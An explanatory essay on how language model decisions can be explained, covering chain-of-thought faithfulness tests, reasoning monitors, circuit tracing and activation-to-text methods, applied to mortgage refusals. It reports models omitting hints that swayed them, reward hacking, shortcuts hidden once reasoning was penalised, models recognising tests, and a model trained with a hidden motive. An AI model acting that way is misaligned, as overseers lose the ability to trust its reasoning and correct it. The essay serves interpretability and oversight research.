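Unlike a lender's scoring model, a large language model can write out its own reasons. Researchers can also examine the calculations inside the network, which LIME and SHAP ignore. This has led to three kinds of explanation, each representing something different. Written reasoning is text that the model produces on its way to an answer, and it does not necessarily report what determined the answer. Circuit tracing describes a second, more readable network that imitates the first, so the objection that an explanation is only a model of a model applies to it too. Activation-to-text methods describe in words the numbers inside the network at one moment.

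### Written reasoning

Many language models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a SHAP chart, which has no effect on the score it explains, these steps can affect the answer, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. But the model's internal computation can also determine the answer before the steps are written, so that they merely lead up to it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. The models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases they did not need the steps they had written.

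Another common test plants a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first put a multiple-choice question to a model and recorded its answer. He then repeated the question with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. If the model switched to that option, he counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is

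$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. They reported a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

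Young tested 12 newer or comparable models, all with publicly available weights, on 498 questions. Their rates of acknowledging hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its 2025 result, but this is not good evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit, his criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and the supplier may have updated the model.

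The results also depended on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young's main analysis used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
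|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for expert opinion probably arises because the word search counts any mention of the professor. A model might mention the professor's view, write that it will solve the problem independently and then choose the professor's answer anyway. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the second procedure and seventh under the first.

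A further word search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This matters for anyone who receives a decision from such a model, because a company may show them only the final answer.

The planted-hint test can reveal an omission, but a model that passes may still leave out influences that nobody planted. Some answers may also have switched to the hinted option for an unrelated reason, since any change to a prompt can alter the output. Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that existing tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) planted no hints and looked for inconsistencies, such as different arguments for the same answer to two contradictory questions.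 Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but were still not entirely faithful.

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to a developer. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one language model read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, on programming tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The monitoring model caught this far more effectively when it read the reasoning than when it saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

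Training can destroy this advantage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so someone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts taken, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

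In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) discusses the same figures and adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning. Nobody noticed this when the model was released because the relevant test did not yet exist.

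*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has made similar mistakes, and warns that later models could partly inherit the distorted reasoning if developers train them on it. Even if developers avoid such mistakes, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that pressure on the graded answer can affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

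Newer models also depend less on writing down their steps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling the content of its written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

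### Circuit tracing

Researchers who instead look inside the network find long lists of numbers called activations, which the network calculates between its input and its output. A single neuron can respond to apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept.

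A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover these concepts. It rebuilds the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a 2023 paper, found that such features were easier to interpret than those from other methods.

Circuit tracing extends this idea from describing activations to replacing part of the calculation. In the version that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, the replacement keeps the original's attention layers, which move information between words. Trained features take over from the other main type of layer, which transforms the information at each word. If $y_\ell$ is the output of the original's layer $\ell$ and $\hat y_\ell$ the version rebuilt from features, training minimises, in outline,

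$$\sum_\ell\lVert y_\ell-\hat y_\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\times\text{(penalty for active features)}$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features, which makes the replacement easier to read but less accurate. Researchers then draw a graph of how the features influenced one another, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

In the best replacement for their smaller test model, the most likely next word was the same as the original's in about half of the cases. A graph of a network that is wrong so often would be a poor explanation of any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original and add an error term to each layer:

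$$e_\ell=y_\ell-\hat y_\ell$$

The corrected network gives exactly the original's output on that prompt because it is built to, just as SHAP values always add up to the applicant's score. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. If a layer's output is 10 and the features supply 7, the graph includes the remaining 3 as an error, with no explanation of what it represents or what produced it. The attention patterns are copied from the original, so the graph also doesn't show why the network drew on one word and not another. The corrections don't fit other prompts, so the graph is a local explanation.

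Poor reconstruction was already a concern with sparse autoencoders. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Circuits need features at several layers, which could reduce performance further. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, guessed that autoencoders could still be useful tools.

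Even an accurate set of features may be too large to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other uninteresting matters. The researchers tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before extracting features. A language model judge preferred these features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn, but it could use them to pick out the right turn from ten candidates only 74% of the time, compared with 95% using the original word-by-word features. Like simple surrogates, the averaged features were easier to use because they left out detail.

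Cammarata thinks the second network may be unnecessary. He argues that weak tools and fixable faults in the design of early networks made their neurons look harder to interpret than they were. After ordinary improvements to one image model's design, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. He calls his view a working hypothesis and extends it to most neurons in much larger models. If he is right, researchers could study the original network directly and avoid the errors of a replacement.

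### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training a copy of a language model to describe the original's activations in ordinary prose. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description showed that the model had chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before reaching the end of the line.

Nobody has a correct description to compare this with, so the method checks it by a round trip. One copy of the model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into text. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards a small value of

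$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

A low reconstruction error shows that the text carries information about the activation, but a human reader may not take the same information from it as the reconstructor does. Because the two copies train together, a phrase could help the reconstructor even if its ordinary meaning is false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful or readable explanations, although they found that the text became more informative as training went on.

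Some descriptions are demonstrably wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model had read. A reader can catch such a mistake by checking the transcript, but statements about the model's internal reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm those themes by other methods.

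Its results suggest that the descriptions contain useful evidence. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions contained signs 16% of the time that the model had identified the situation as a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. That difference is in the expected direction, but the verbaliser might be responding to differences in style and subject between tests and real conversations.

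A stronger check used a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Access to the descriptions raised automated investigators' success rate at identifying the motive from less than 3% to 12–15%, but most attempts still failed. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation.

The Jacobian lens, a method that requires less computation, averages gradients over many positions in the text and uses the result as a single linear map from a layer's activations to words. Noisy gradients can spoil the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) divide the activations into clusters, calculate a separate map for each and combine the maps in a way that mostly discards the poor ones. The revised lens more reliably found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, but it is still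 a linear approximation to a nonlinear network.

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Its reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less as they improve. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's researchers described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

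### Testing explanations by intervention

Supporters of these methods can reply that researchers can change the network itself, which is a more direct test than changing its input. Suppose a lender's language model refuses an application and may have inferred the applicant's ethnicity from her postcode. If an auditor changes the postcode, the local house prices and the distance to her job change too. If the auditor can instead find the activations that represent ethnicity and suppress only those, the application stays the same, and a reversal of the refusal would be evidence that the inference contributed to it. Two models that give the same answer to every possible application could still respond differently to this test, so it can distinguish mechanisms that no change to the input could.

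Researchers have used such interventions successfully. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, cites Anthropic's use of activation steering to study how awareness of being tested affected a Claude model. Activation steering pushes a network's activations in a chosen direction. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach describes how Anthropic's researchers changed what the model wrote by editing the text descriptions of activations. He regards this as causal evidence in specific examples, but not a complete reading of the model.

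Interventions also have weaknesses. Suppressing an activation can put the network into a state that no real application would produce, much as deleting a feature can create an implausible applicant. The suppressed activations may also carry other information, such as local house prices, in which case the auditor still couldn't tell which information affected the decision. If another part of the network compensates, the decision may stay the same even though the suppressed part had contributed to it.

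A neat causal explanation is not enough either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, like some saliency maps, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. In the postcode case, the auditor could at least suppress other activations of similar size and check whether the refusal reverses just as often.

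### What a refused applicant could use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites mortgage assessment as a field where the opacity of AI models blocks their use because the law requires decisions to be explainable. A language model can easily produce a fluent reason for refusing a mortgage, but the lender would still have to establish that it was the actual reason.

An applicant could make some use of the model's written reasoning if she were allowed to read it. If it mentions a debt that is not hers, she has grounds to ask for a correction, whether or not that debt decided the outcome. Omissions are much less informative, because her foreign-sounding name could have affected the outcome even if the reasoning never mentions it.

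To find out whether the applicant's name affected the decision, someone can adapt the planted-hint test and run her application again under another name. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run of each version is not enough. If the model refuses the application in 70 of 100 runs under her own name and 40 of 100 under the other, the name very probably matters, whatever reasoning the model gives. Repeated runs can also check a counterfactual, such as whether the model would usually have approved a smaller loan. Neither test requires the model to explain itself truthfully or anyone to look inside it.

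Circuit tracing and activation-to-text methods require access to the network's internals, which a lender that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Anthropic notes that trained researchers have to interpret outputs such as circuit graphs. These methods are therefore more likely to help an applicant through a regulator or a court-appointed expert, particularly when she suspects that the model inferred something that is not in her file. An expert can treat a translated activation as a lead and test it, whereas an applicant reading a refusal letter could not tell an invented detail, like the white jacket, from a real reason.
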